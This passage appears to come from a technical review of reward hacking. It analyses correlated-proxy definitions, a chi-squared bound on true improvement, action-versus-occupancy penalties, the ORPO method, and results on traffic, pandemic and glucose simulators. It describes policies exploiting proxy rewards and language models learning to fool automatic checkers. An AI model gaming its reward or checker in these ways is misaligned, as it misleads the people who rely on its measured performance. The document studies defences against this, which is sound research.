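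The two papers measured the correlation between proxy and true reward differently. Pan and colleagues ran each of two policies 30 times and correlated each run's total proxy reward with its total true reward. One policy was a network less than 1% of the way through training, and the other was the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues correlated the rewards of single state-action pairs under a base policy that imitates human driving. Neither of the policies Pan and colleagues used resembles this base policy, because the first has barely learned to drive and the second is the best at exploiting the proxy.

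The choice of unit alone can reverse the sign. In this made-up example, each run has one congested moment and one clear moment:

| | Congested moment | Clear moment | Average of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, the car merges promptly | Speed 10, true reward −6 | Speed 30, true reward −1 | Speed 20, true reward −3.5 |
| Run B, the car waits on the ramp | Speed 12, true reward −7 | Speed 32, true reward −2 | Speed 22, true reward −4.5 |

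Across the four moments, speed and true reward have a correlation of 0.96 because congestion lowers both. But the run with the higher average speed has the lower true reward. Speed looks like an excellent proxy from moment to moment, so a designer would have to compare whole runs to see the problem.

Neither paper computes both correlations on the same runs, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the unit of measurement and how much from the policy. The 2022 result does not contradict the definition, which uses single state-action pairs under the base policy. It is still a reason for caution, because training selects policies by their average reward over whole runs, and a positive correlation across state-action pairs does not imply that policies with a higher proxy return have a higher true return. Any guarantee has to account for changes in how often the new policy visits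 each state-action pair.

### A lower bound on the true improvement

Laidlaw and colleagues prove such a guarantee. It limits how much true reward a policy can lose, given its gain in proxy reward, the correlation r, and how far its occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. They measure that movement with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ ( μ_π − μ_base )² / μ_base

Dividing by μ_base heavily penalizes time spent in states the base policy rarely visits. If the base policy splits its time evenly between two kinds of state and the new policy splits it 75/25, χ² is 0.25. If the base policy spends one ten-thousandth of its time stopped on a ramp and the new policy spends half, χ² is about 2,500.

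The proof starts from D = X − rY, the part of the standardized proxy that the true reward does not account for. Under the base policy, X and Y have mean 0 and variance 1, so D has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Because that mean is zero, subtracting it changes nothing, and the average of D under the new policy is

E_π[D] = Σ ( μ_π − μ_base ) D = Σ ( √μ_base · D ) · ( ( μ_π − μ_base ) / √μ_base )

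The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. Here, the squares of the first factor sum to the variance of D, and those of the second sum to χ². Therefore

E_π[D] ≤ √( (1 − r²) χ² )

The left-hand side is also the gain in proxy reward minus r times the gain in true reward, with each gain measured from the base policy in that reward's standard deviations. Rearranging gives the theorem:

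true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ) / r

Suppose r is 0.6, χ² is 0.25 and the proxy gain is 0.45. The square root is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.05 / 0.6, or about 0.083 standard deviations. With a proxy gain of 0.30, the bound is −0.10 / 0.6, so the true reward may fall, but by no more than about 0.17 standard deviations.

A gain of 0.45 is a demanding requirement. By the same inequality, the proxy gain can never exceed √χ², which is 0.5 here. The policy must therefore achieve more than 80% of the largest conceivable proxy gain for its distance before the theorem promises any improvement. The required share depends only on r:

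| Correlation r | Share of the largest proxy gain needed | Best possible guarantee when χ² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44% | 0.31 standard deviations |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 0.08 |

The division by r in the theorem seems to suggest that a worse proxy gives a better guarantee. The table shows that it doesn't, because a lower r also increases the subtracted term, and that effect is stronger. (The paper's commentary describes the bound as decreasing in r, which is the wrong way round. Its own lemma shows that the best possible guarantee increases with r.)

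Multiplying the right-hand side by constants and dropping terms that do not depend on the policy turns the theorem into a training objective:

maximize J(π, R̃) − λ √χ², where λ = σ_R̃ √(1 − r²)

This is the objective that ORPO, their training method, approximates.

### What the guarantee needs

The formula for λ contains r, which nobody can calculate without the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues propose checking in practice whether the bound rises above zero, but that check also needs r. But r depends only on states the base policy visits, so people could estimate it by scoring a sample of ordinary driving or past lockdown decisions, even if they could not anticipate every exploit. A cautious underestimate is enough, since for a fixed policy the guarantee only improves as r rises. For hand-written rewards like those of the three simulators, though, the paper gives no procedure for estimating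 r without the true reward, and in their experiments Laidlaw and colleagues instead try a range of penalty coefficients.

The theorem assumes that the new policy visits only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits. Otherwise χ² is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. Liu and colleagues, who train against the worst reward that the correlation allows, likewise note that the correlation does not constrain the reward on unvisited pairs. Laidlaw and colleagues present this freedom as a strength of their definition, because it lets the proxy be arbitrarily wrong in strange situations, as real proxies are. But it also means that the theorem gives no support for a real improvement that requires doing something the base policy never does.

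Even within familiar states, the bound may never rise above zero. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this by constructing examples for every r between 0 and 1. In the example for r = 0.5, the base policy spends a third of its time in each of three situations. The true and proxy rewards are 1 and 1 in the first, −1 and 0 in the second, and 0 and −1 in the third. The agent can move time from the second situation to the first but has no control over the third. Moving all of it is best, and raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations. But the proxy gain is 0.41 and the subtracted term is 0.71, and dividing the difference by r gives a bound of about −0.60. Moving less time shrinks both numbers in proportion, so the bound stays negative.

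Laidlaw and colleagues reply that maximizing the bound is safe even then. The bound is exactly zero for the base policy, so if r is correct and optimization is perfect, a policy that maximizes the bound scores at least zero and cannot have a lower true reward than the base policy. At worst, training returns the base policy. They also construct examples, again for every r, in which the bound can be positive and maximizing it yields the best policy for the true reward.

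For realistic tasks, the evidence comes from experiments in which true reward often rose above the base policy's. This supports the training method but is weak evidence that the bound was positive, because true reward can rise substantially while the bound stays below zero, as in the example with three situations.

Whether a policy counts as hacking also depends on the base policy. A traffic policy with a true reward of −2.0 does better than the policy that imitates human driving, which scores −2.28, but it would count as hacking if the base policy scored −1.5. Changing the base policy also changes r, because the correlation is taken over the states that the base policy visits. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use weaker base policies on traffic and glucose, so a policy's true reward has to be lower to count as hacking.

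Laidlaw answers that the base policy is not arbitrary, because it represents the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the proxy. That is a good reason to use it for measuring correlation, but a weaker reason to use it as the threshold, since the natural comparison there is with whatever the designer would otherwise deploy. For traffic the two are the same, because human driving is both what the designer had in mind and what the roads have now. But a hospital might write its proxy with an old insulin controller in mind and already use a better one. A new policy could then beat the old controller, and so not count as hacking, while leaving patients worse off than they are today.

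## Penalizing changed actions or changed states

A designer who has a base policy can train a new policy on the proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. How well this works depends on what the penalty measures. An action penalty compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. An occupancy penalty compares how much time they spend in each state. The two penalties can differ widely, because a small change in actions can lead to very different states, and a large change may have no effect on which states the agent visits.

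### The action penalty

The action penalty is the average KL divergence between the two action distributions, taken over the states that the new policy visits:

maximize J(π, R̃) − λ · A(π)

A(π) = (1 − γ) · E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π_base(· | sₜ) ) ]

Here R̃ is the proxy reward and λ is the penalty coefficient. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training on the proxy, and a very large λ keeps the policy from moving away from the base policy. The penalty takes little computation because both policies are networks that output action probabilities.

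*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) traces this kind of penalty to control theory literature and calls it a key ingredient of training language models from human feedback. A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or piece of a word, and training programs often compute the penalty token by token. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program subtracts a multiple of log π(token) − log π_base(token) at every token, while the reward model's score usually comes only at the end of the answer. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains models on problems with automatically checkable answers, follows other recent work and drops the penalty by setting its coefficient to zero.

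Pan and colleagues' Polynomaly detectors measure the same kind of distance, but not with KL. If a detector that averages over a whole run can miss a few decisive actions, so can a penalty that averages the same way.

### Slightly less insulin at every step

*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), the first version of *Correlated Proxies*, argued that action penalties are a poor defence against reward hacking in general. Its opening example is a car on a cliff road, where a slightly higher chance of a sharp right turn is enough to cause disaster. In the glucose task, an agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step has almost the same action distribution as the base policy, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range.

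The penalty can be small. As a hypothetical example, suppose the base policy's doses follow a normal distribution with mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.05, and the new policy lowers the mean to 0.09. The KL divergence is the squared difference in means divided by twice the variance, or 0.0001 / 0.005 = 0.02. Halving the mean dose would give 0.5. Because A(π) is an average, it stays at 0.02 whether the patient gets 10% less insulin for an hour or for all 20 days of the run.

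The action penalty might catch this if the base policy responds to high glucose with more insulin, as a good controller would. The penalty compares the two policies in states the new policy has reached, so the gap between them should then widen as the patient gets worse. But the base policy learned from mostly ordinary states, so its output for a patient in that condition may be arbitrary, in which case staying close to it would not protect the patient.

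The opposite error also occurs. In a tomato-watering gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues compared a safe policy with two others, a better policy and one that stands at the sprinkler. The sprinkler policy was closer to the safe policy in action distribution, but the better policy was closer in occupancy because it and the safe policy both spend most of their time watering tomatoes.

### The occupancy penalty

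The occupancy penalty replaces A(π) with a divergence between occupancy measures:

maximize J(π, R̃) − λ · D( μ_π ‖ μ_base )

where D is either the KL divergence or the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Because returns are linear in occupancy, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the returns of two policies can differ by at most Σ |μ_π − μ_base|, whatever the reward function is. A designer can therefore limit the loss of true reward without knowing the true reward.

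A similar bound exists for action distributions, but it contains the factor 1 / (1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. To get the same guarantee by limiting only changes in actions, the designer then has to set the limit 100 times tighter, which may prevent the policy from improving.

### A counterexample with four states

In the later version of the paper, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that action penalties cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their proof (of Theorem A.5) constructs an environment with four states. With a correlation r of 0.5, it looks like this:

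| State | Share of the base policy's time | True reward | Proxy reward | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | +1 | +1 | Only stay |
| 2 | 37.5% | −1 | −1 | Only stay |
| 3 | 12.5% | +1 | −1 | Stay, or leave for state 4 |
| 4 | 12.5% | −1 | +1 | Only stay |

Under the base policy, the two rewards agree 75% of the time and disagree 25% of the time, so their correlation is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Both returns are zero. The proxy is exactly wrong in the only place where the agent has a choice, even though it looks reasonable overall.

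Let γ be 0.99. The base policy leaves state 3 with probability 1% at each step, and a new policy leaves it with probability 2%. The share of time in state 3 falls from 12.5% to 8.3%, and the share in state 4 rises from 12.5% to 16.7%. The proxy return rises by 0.083 and the true return falls by 0.083.

In this construction, the base policy leaves with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, and the new policy leaves with probability 2(1 − γ). The next table shows what happens as γ approaches 1.

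| Discount factor γ | Chance of leaving state 3 | Loss of true reward | Action penalty A(π) | KL between state occupancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% → 20% | 0.080 | 0.0038 | 0.013 |
| 0.99 | 1% → 2% | 0.083 | 0.00033 | 0.014 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.083 | 0.00003 | 0.014 |

The change in action probabilities shrinks by a factor of ten from row to row, and the action penalty shrinks by roughly the same factor. The loss stays about the same because a higher discount factor gives later steps more weight, so a small chance of leaving has more steps in which to take effect. For any fixed λ, a high enough γ makes the action penalty smaller than the proxy gain of 0.083. The occupancy divergence barely changes because it directly measures the shift from state 3 to state 4.

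The theorem applies to every f-divergence, including KL and chi-squared, and to any increasing function of that divergence, such as its square root. For each such penalty and each r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy scores better than the base policy on the penalized objective but has a lower true reward. A more thorough search would not help here, because the true and proxy returns from states 3 and 4 are exact opposites, so every policy that gains proxy reward loses the same amount of true reward.

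The new policy scores worse than the old one under the chi-squared occupancy objective, because the penalty exceeds the proxy gain. With γ at 0.99, √χ² between the two policies' state occupancies is 0.166. The theorem that bounds the true improvement uses λ = √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.866, so the penalty is 0.866 × 0.166 ≈ 0.144.

The theorem is limited because it fixes the penalty, including its coefficient, before constructing an environment where that penalty fails. In the environment with γ = 0.99, a KL action penalty with λ above about 250 would rule out this policy. A designer could also multiply λ by 1 / (1 − γ), which would keep the penalty in the table between 0.032 and 0.038 in all three rows but would also penalize harmless changes in action 100 times more at γ = 0.99.

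An earlier result on that trade-off, from the first version, shows that in some environments an arbitrarily small KL action divergence can reduce true reward by nearly its whole possible range, while every optimal policy lies arbitrarily far from the base policy. In those environments, a limit tight enough to prevent the hack also rules out the best policies. Both results concern worst cases, and experiments are needed to show whether traffic, epidemics and insulin dosing resemble them.

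The counterexample also doesn't show that every occupancy penalty is safe. The guarantee covers the √χ² penalty with a large enough coefficient, but it doesn't cover occupancy KL. If the coefficient is too small, the proxy reward can outweigh any penalty.

### Why chi-squared restrains extreme departures

Write ρ for the ratio μ_π / μ_base, which is how many times more often the new policy visits a state-action pair than the base policy does. Both divergences are averages over the new policy's visits:

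KL = E_π[ log ρ ]

χ² = E_π[ ρ − 1 ]

When the new policy visits a state-action pair twice as often as the base policy does, the pair contributes 0.69 to the KL average and 1 to the chi-squared average. When it visits the pair 1,000 times as often, the contributions are 6.9 and 999. The KL penalty therefore grows much less than the chi-squared penalty as the new policy moves from unusual behaviour to behaviour that the base policy almost never shows.

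A one-step example shows the effect on the policy. Suppose the base policy takes some action once in 10,000 times, and the proxy mistakenly pays 10λ more for it than for anything else. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each action's base probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales. The rare action gets a factor of about 22,000, and the new policy takes it 69% of the time. With √χ², shifting a small amount of probability p to the rare action gains 10λp and costs about 100λp, so the best policy doesn't move at all. (If the proxy paid more than 100λ, the policy would switch completely. Chi-squared also needs a suitable coefficient, and the same λ does not mean the same strength for the two penalties.)

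Correlation limits the variance of the proxy's error under the base policy, but not the size of a rare error. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, an error that occurs once in 10,000 steps can be as large as 100. For a policy that is always in the state with that error, the √χ² penalty is about 100, which matches the largest error the proxy could have there. The KL penalty is only log 10,000, or 9.2. This is why the guarantee uses chi-squared.

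### States alone, or states and actions

The occupancy measure can count state-action pairs or only states. State-only occupancy is

μ_π(s) = Σₐ μ_π(s, a)

If both rewards depend only on the state, the guarantee also holds for the state-only penalty, by the same proof. The designer then has no reason to penalize an agent for reaching the same states by different actions. Laidlaw and colleagues found that state-only penalties tend to do better when the true reward depends mainly on the state, and they recommend trying both kinds of penalty.

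For KL, there is an exact relation between the penalties. The probability μ_π(s, a) is μ_π(s) times π(a | s), and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, which gives

KL over state-action pairs = KL over states + A(π)

The state-action penalty is therefore the action penalty plus a term for where the agent ends up. In the four-state example at γ = 0.99, the state-action penalty is 0.0144, and the action penalty accounts for only 0.0003 of that.

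### ORPO, step by step

Neither occupancy measure can be written down for a realistic simulator, because it would require listing every state-action pair. ORPO (Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization) estimates their ratio from samples instead. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and the base policy, and collect the same number of runs from each.
2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two policies' state-action pairs apart.
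3. Use the discriminator's output to estimate the chi-squared divergence.
4. Subtract a penalty from the proxy reward of each pair that the current policy visited.
5. Update the policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards, and start again.

In step 2, the discriminator gives each pair a score d(s, a), and training minimizes

E_π[ log(1 + e^(−d)) ] + E_base[ log(1 + e^d) ]

The first term favours high scores for the current policy's pairs, and the second favours low scores for the base policy's. If the current policy visits a pair with frequency p and the base policy visits it with frequency q, setting the derivative to zero gives e^d = p / q. A perfectly trained discriminator therefore outputs the logarithm of ρ. If 80% of the samples of a pair come from the current policy, the pair's score is log 4, or about 1.39.

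Step 3 follows from the formula for chi-squared: average e^d − 1 over the current policy's pairs. Call the result χ̂². Step 4 then uses the adjusted reward

R′(s, a) = R̃(s, a) − ( λ / √χ̂² ) · ( e^d − 1 )

This comes from the gradient of the penalty. Differentiating √χ² gives a factor of 1 / (2√χ²), and differentiating χ² gives 2ρ for each pair, so the twos cancel. Subtracting 1 from the ratio lowers the penalty by the same amount everywhere, so it does not affect which policy is best.

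Suppose λ is 0.8 and χ̂² is 0.25, so the multiplier is 1.6. If the current policy visits a pair three times as often as the base policy, the reward for that pair falls by 1.6 × 2 = 3.2. If it visits a pair half as often, the reward rises by 0.8. The penalty thus discourages the agent from visiting pairs more often than the base policy does, and rewards it for returning to pairs it visits less often. PPO needs no changes because it still receives an ordinary reward for each step.

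The KL version subtracts λd instead. A designer who has no base policy but has one known to hack can flip the sign of the discriminator term, which rewards the agent for visiting different states from the hacking policy. The agent may still find a different hack.

The exponential in e^d makes the chi-squared version fragile, since a modest error in the score becomes a large error in the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues use two devices to keep training stable:

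- They clip the discriminator term, so that it can change the reward of any one pair by at most a fixed amount.
- They trim the average in step 3, dropping the largest 1% and smallest 1% of values.

Without clipping, training crashed with numerical errors. Making the clipping limit ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results. But clipping weakens the link to the theory, which relies on very large penalties for very unusual behaviour. In the pandemic task, the limit is 0.1 and the proxy's standard deviation is 0.08, so the penalty on any pair is at most about 1.25 standard deviations of proxy reward. In the glucose task, the limit is 10 billion, which is effectively no limit. Trimming removes the same extreme ratios from χ̂², but step 4 divides by √χ̂², so an estimate that is too low makes the penalty stronger.

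The method also depends on how well the discriminator has learned. Laidlaw and colleagues found that its output in the glucose task closely matched the true log ratio of state occupancies, but Liu and colleagues later reported that the original implementation trains it too little. Updating the policy before the discriminator made little difference in most tasks, but results on the pandemic simulator varied much more between runs.

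### Why the penalties coincide for language models

If action penalties are so weak, their long use in language-model training needs an explanation. Developers usually treat a whole response as a single action. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, the model produces one response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. The prompt is the state, and the model has no influence over which prompts come up. The occupancy of a prompt and response is then

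μ_π(s, a) = μ₀(s) · π(a | s)

where μ₀(s) is the frequency of the prompt. When two policies are compared, this frequency cancels from the ratio and leaves the ratio of response probabilities. The action and occupancy divergences are therefore equal, and this holds for every f-divergence, including chi-squared. Choosing between KL and chi-squared still matters, but choosing between actions and occupancies doesn't.

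It also means that language models don't need a discriminator, because the model itself supplies the probabilities. For their language-model task, Laidlaw and colleagues add the penalty directly to the training loss. With w for the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a response, the chi-squared term is

λ ( w + 1/w − 2 )

The average of 1/w over responses from the current policy is 1, so the whole expression averages λχ². Including 1/w makes the term smallest when the two probabilities are equal and makes the estimate less noisy.

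The equivalence also holds for KL when each token is a separate action. The state is then the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The probability of reaching that text is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of terms already in the action penalty. The two penalties differ only by the constant factor 1 / (1 − γ), so rescaling the coefficient makes them equal. This argument relies on the logarithm turning the product into a sum, so it doesn't extend to chi-squared.

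In the three simulators, by contrast, many histories lead to the same state. A patient can reach the same glucose level through many different sequences of meals and doses, and occupancy depends only on the level. If the state recorded the agent's entire history, the two KL penalties would coincide on the simulators as well, up to the same constant. Occupancy penalties offer something new only when the state leaves out how the agent got there but keeps what matters to the true reward.

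Even where the penalties coincide, staying close to the base policy gives only partial protection. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses language-model training with an automatic checker that makes mistakes, points out that a KL penalty limits how far the model moves but not in which direction. The chance of exploiting the checker stays low if it was low in the base policy and the model hasn't moved far. Within that distance, the penalty cannot distinguish learning to solve more problems from learning to fool the checker.

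## How the penalties compared on the three simulators

The arguments against action penalties rest on worst cases, so these penalties might work better on realistic tasks. To test this, Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on each simulator's proxy reward with six different penalties: KL and chi-squared divergence, each measured between action distributions, state occupancies and state-action occupancies. They tried seven coefficients for each chi-squared penalty and 13 or 14 for each KL penalty, and ran every setting with five random seeds, for a total of 186 settings and 930 training runs across the three simulators.

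The result for each setting is the median true reward of the five runs, with the standard deviation across them. The comparison policies were trained either on the proxy with no penalty or directly on the true reward.

The researchers tuned the training settings so that an agent with no penalty would hack, and they chose networks large enough to hack consistently. Because they set up the experiment to produce the collapse without a penalty, the findings are the scores with a penalty.

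### The best score of each penalty

The three true rewards have different scales, so it helps to convert each score into the share of the possible improvement that a penalty achieved:

share = (score − base policy's score) / (score after training on the true reward − base policy's score)

A share of 0% means training did no better than the base policy, and 100% means it did as well as training on the true reward. On traffic, for example, the base policy scores −2.28, training with the action KL penalty scores −1.33, and training on the true reward scores −0.93. The penalty's share is therefore 0.95 / 1.35, or 70%.

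The table gives each penalty's score at its best coefficient, with the share in brackets. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, actions | −1.33 (70%) | −12.20 (1%) | −73.4 (−3%) |
| KL, states | −1.47 (60%) | −10.24 (21%) | −58.4 (49%) |
| KL, state-action pairs | −1.25 (76%) | −11.73 (6%) | −48.9 (81%) |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 (73%) | −12.29 (0%) | −74.8 (−7%) |
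| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 (7%) | −10.68 (16%) | −54.3 (63%) |
| Chi-squared, state-action pairs | −1.15 (84%) | −11.17 (11%) | −47.5 (86%) |
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

(For state-only KL on traffic, another coefficient had a slightly better median, −1.34, but at least one of its five runs failed badly.)

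With a good coefficient, every penalty prevented the collapse. On the pandemic and glucose simulators, the action penalties did this by keeping the policy about as good as the base policy. That makes the training pointless, since the designer already had the base policy. On glucose, none of the 21 action-penalty settings had a median score above the base policy's. The best occupancy penalties closed 84% of the gap on traffic, 21% on the pandemic and 86% on glucose.

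Occupancy penalties had their clearest advantage on glucose, where the theory gives the strongest reason to expect one because small changes in dose add up. On traffic, action penalties did nearly as well, because parking a car on a ramp takes a large and sustained change in behaviour, which incurs a substantial action penalty. The detection results in the 2024 preprint fit this pattern. Action divergence identified hacking almost as well as occupancy divergence on traffic, but much less well on glucose.

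On the pandemic simulator, even the best penalty closed only a fifth of the gap. A penalty limits how far the agent follows the proxy, but it can't add what the proxy leaves out, which here is political cost. Training on the true reward could reduce that cost directly, which is probably why it reached −2.65 while no penalty did better than −10.

State-action chi-squared performs best on traffic and glucose, but state-only KL is best on the pandemic simulator. State-only chi-squared closes 63% of the gap on glucose but only 7% on traffic. The traffic rewards include acceleration, which the policy controls directly, so a penalty that ignores actions may miss something. But state-only KL closes 60% of the gap on traffic, so that can't be the whole explanation.

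### Is chi-squared better than KL?

Only the chi-squared penalty comes with a theoretical guarantee of true improvement, but in the experiments it had at most a small advantage. Among state-action penalties, it beat KL on all three simulators. On traffic, chi-squared scored −1.15 and KL −1.25, but other training choices mattered almost as much. The chi-squared score fell to −1.24 when Laidlaw and colleagues made the clipping limit ten times larger, and also when they trained the policy before the discriminator. On glucose, chi-squared beat KL by 1.4, and the same two changes worsened its score by 0.4 and 0.7.

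KL's lead on the pandemic simulator is no firmer. State-only KL worked about equally well at seven coefficients from 0.012 to 1.2, with medians between −10.24 and −11.03. The table shows the best of these, and picking the best of several noisy results usually overstates performance. The seven medians average −10.67, which closes about 17% of the gap instead of 21% and is practically the same as the best chi-squared score of −10.68.

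On the language-model task, the best true rewards were close, at 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, but chi-squared was more consistent. When GPT-4o mini judged the models' answers against the base policy's, the five chi-squared models won 52% to 54% of the time. The KL models' win rates ranged from 12% to 54% because one of them had hacked its reward.

### What happens when the coefficient is wrong

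A best score shows what a penalty can do for a designer who happens to choose the right coefficient. The full sweeps show how much room there is for error, and on traffic there is very little on one side. These are the traffic results around the point where each penalty stops working:

| Penalty | Best coefficient | Next smaller coefficient tried |
|---|---|---|
| KL, actions | 0.00025: −1.33 | 0.0001: −45.72 |
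| KL, state-action pairs | 0.0001: −1.25 | 0.00005: −53.39 |
| Chi-squared, actions | 0.0001: −1.29 | 0.00004: −50.84 |
| Chi-squared, state-action pairs | 0.00004: −1.15 | 0.00002: −1.35 |

The last row looks milder than the others because its median obscures failed runs. At a coefficient of 0.00002, the standard deviation across the five seeds is 30.28, compared with 0.06 at the best coefficient. Two of the five runs most likely hacked the proxy, since three scores of about −1.35 and two of about −57 would give a standard deviation close to 30. Two failures out of five can leave the median almost unchanged. Halving the coefficient again, to 0.00001, lowers the median to −54.35.

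A slightly weak penalty fails completely because a car either merges or parks, with little behaviour in between. Occupancy penalties have the same sharp threshold as action penalties here, so the designer still has to find it when measuring states instead of actions.

On traffic, a penalty that is too strong does much less harm than one that is too weak. An action KL penalty ten times stronger than the best one still scored −1.98, and one 40 times stronger scored −2.11. Both scores beat the base policy's, but they kept little of the best penalty's improvement.

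On glucose, the penalty became less effective gradually as its coefficient was lowered. State-action chi-squared scored −47.5 at its best coefficient, −55.2 at half that and −93.3 at a quarter. Raising the coefficient too far was also harmful. State-action chi-squared fell to −113.3 at five times its best coefficient, far below the base policy's −72.6, and state-action KL fell to −127.3 at twenty times its best coefficient.

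This shouldn't happen in theory, since a very strong penalty should keep the policy at the base policy, where training starts. The likely cause is error in the estimated penalty. The discriminator only approximates the ratio of occupancies, and a large coefficient multiplies its errors along with the signal, so training fits the policy to those errors. Whatever the cause, a designer cannot assume that a strong occupancy penalty will, at worst, return the base policy.

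The choice of coefficient matters least on the pandemic simulator, once the penalty is strong enough. State-only KL kept its advantage over the base policy across a hundredfold range of coefficients. This may be partly because raising the coefficient has little further effect once the penalty reaches the clipping limit. At a coefficient of 0.006, just below this range, the median was −58.08, about twice as bad as training with no penalty, although the five runs varied enormously.

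### The coefficient that theory would choose

The theorem behind ORPO gives the chi-squared coefficient as λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy and r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. The designer can measure σ without knowing the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues list σ as 0.0002 for traffic, 0.08 for the pandemic and 0.05 for glucose.

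Dividing their chi-squared coefficients by these values gives the same seven multiples, from 0.01 to 1, for every simulator. Each multiple corresponds to a value of r in the formula, so the sweep can be read as a series of guesses about how good the proxy is. The results below are for state-action chi-squared.

| λ / σ | Implied r | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164.0 |
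| 0.02 | 0.9998 | −58.21 | −11.17 | −127.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.9987 | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −47.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | −1.38 | −12.34 | −50.9 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113.3 |

The best multiple on traffic and glucose is 0.2. The best chi-squared results on the pandemic simulator and the tomato-watering gridworld also use a multiple of 0.2, and the pandemic result comes from the state-only penalty. The formula would assign that coefficient to a proxy with a correlation of 0.98.

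A correlation of 0.98 would be remarkably high for a proxy that omits political cost or replaces commute time with speed. Laidlaw and colleagues argue only that their proxies correlate positively with the true rewards. Liu and colleagues, whose training method takes an assumed correlation r as an input, used 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for glucose. They picked the values whose policies had the highest return under the worst true reward that the assumed correlation allows, so these aren't measurements either. If r were 0.3 on traffic, the formula would give a coefficient of 0.95σ, almost five times the one that worked best.

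A coefficient below the theoretical one can still work because the theorem covers the worst possible error in the proxy. The inequality in its proof is tight only if the agent moves towards each state-action pair exactly in proportion to how much the proxy overrates it. A real agent also changes its behaviour in useful ways, such as driving more smoothly, and a penalty designed for the worst case discourages those changes too. The formula is therefore better treated as a cautious setting than as a prediction of the best one.

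Caution sacrifices a moderate amount of performance in these results. A designer who guessed an r of 0.87 for every simulator would have used 0.5σ and closed 67% of the gap on traffic and 74% on glucose, with no real change on the pandemic. A designer who assumed the worst case, an r of zero, would still have improved on the base policy on traffic, but would have scored −113.3 on glucose, well below the base policy.

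Fixing the multiple at 0.2 with state-action chi-squared would have closed 84%, 1% and 86% of the three gaps. This is the most encouraging pattern in the sweeps, because the same rule is used on all three simulators and never does worse than the base policy. But the 0.2 comes from looking at true rewards on these same simulators, so a fair test would apply it to new tasks.

### Choosing without the true reward

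Laidlaw and colleagues chose each best coefficient by its score on the true reward, a kind of selection that Liu and colleagues call infeasible in practice. On glucose, they also tuned the discriminator's input this way. Their 2024 preprint reports better true reward when the discriminator was given less of the patient's history, or only the glucose readings.

The preprint does propose a way to choose the coefficient blind. The designer trains policies with a series of increasing coefficients, measures how far each ends up from the base policy, and picks the coefficient at which that distance drops the most compared with the next smaller one. The idea is that a hacking policy is far away and a safe one is near, so the biggest drop should mark the point where hacking stops. This table shows what the rule achieved with KL penalties:

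| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | −55.10 | −23.10 | −459.9 |
| States | −1.34 | −10.60 | −158.7 |
| State-action pairs | −1.25 | −11.88 | −181.6 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |

According to the preprint, occupancy penalties chosen in this way come close to the best ones. That holds on traffic and the pandemic, apart from an apparent failed run in the state-only traffic result, but not on glucose, where the policies chosen with both occupancy penalties had more than twice the base policy's health risk. Glucose has no sharp boundary between hacking and not hacking, so the biggest drop in distance can come long before the policy is safe. With action penalties, the rule led to a hacking policy on all three simulators.

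Another option is to use no penalty and stop training early. The preprint tests the best case for this by taking the iteration with the highest true reward from each run. This scored −2.24 on traffic, barely better than the base policy, and −78.3 on glucose, slightly worse. On the pandemic simulator, it scored −9.18, which closes 32% of the gap and beats every penalty. But the runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.86, and a designer who can't see the true reward wouldn't know when to stop.

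ORPO's scores may understate what an occupancy penalty can do, because training the discriminator better might improve them. Liu and colleagues reran ORPO with many more discriminator updates in each round, a version they call ORPO*. The resulting policies spent much less time in state-action pairs that the base policy never visits. To test robustness, they chose several correlations with the proxy, sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each, and averaged each policy's return over them. ORPO* varied less than ORPO on both simulators in this test. Its average return was also higher at nearly every correlation on the pandemic simulator, but on the traffic simulator only at correlations of about 0.7 and 0.9.

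### Earlier versions and the opposite penalty

This work appeared in three versions. In a 2023 workshop paper, Laidlaw and colleagues tested occupancy penalties only on a simple gridworld and the traffic simulator. The March 2024 preprint added the pandemic and glucose simulators but used only KL penalties. The third version introduced the correlation-based definition, chi-squared penalties and the language-model task.

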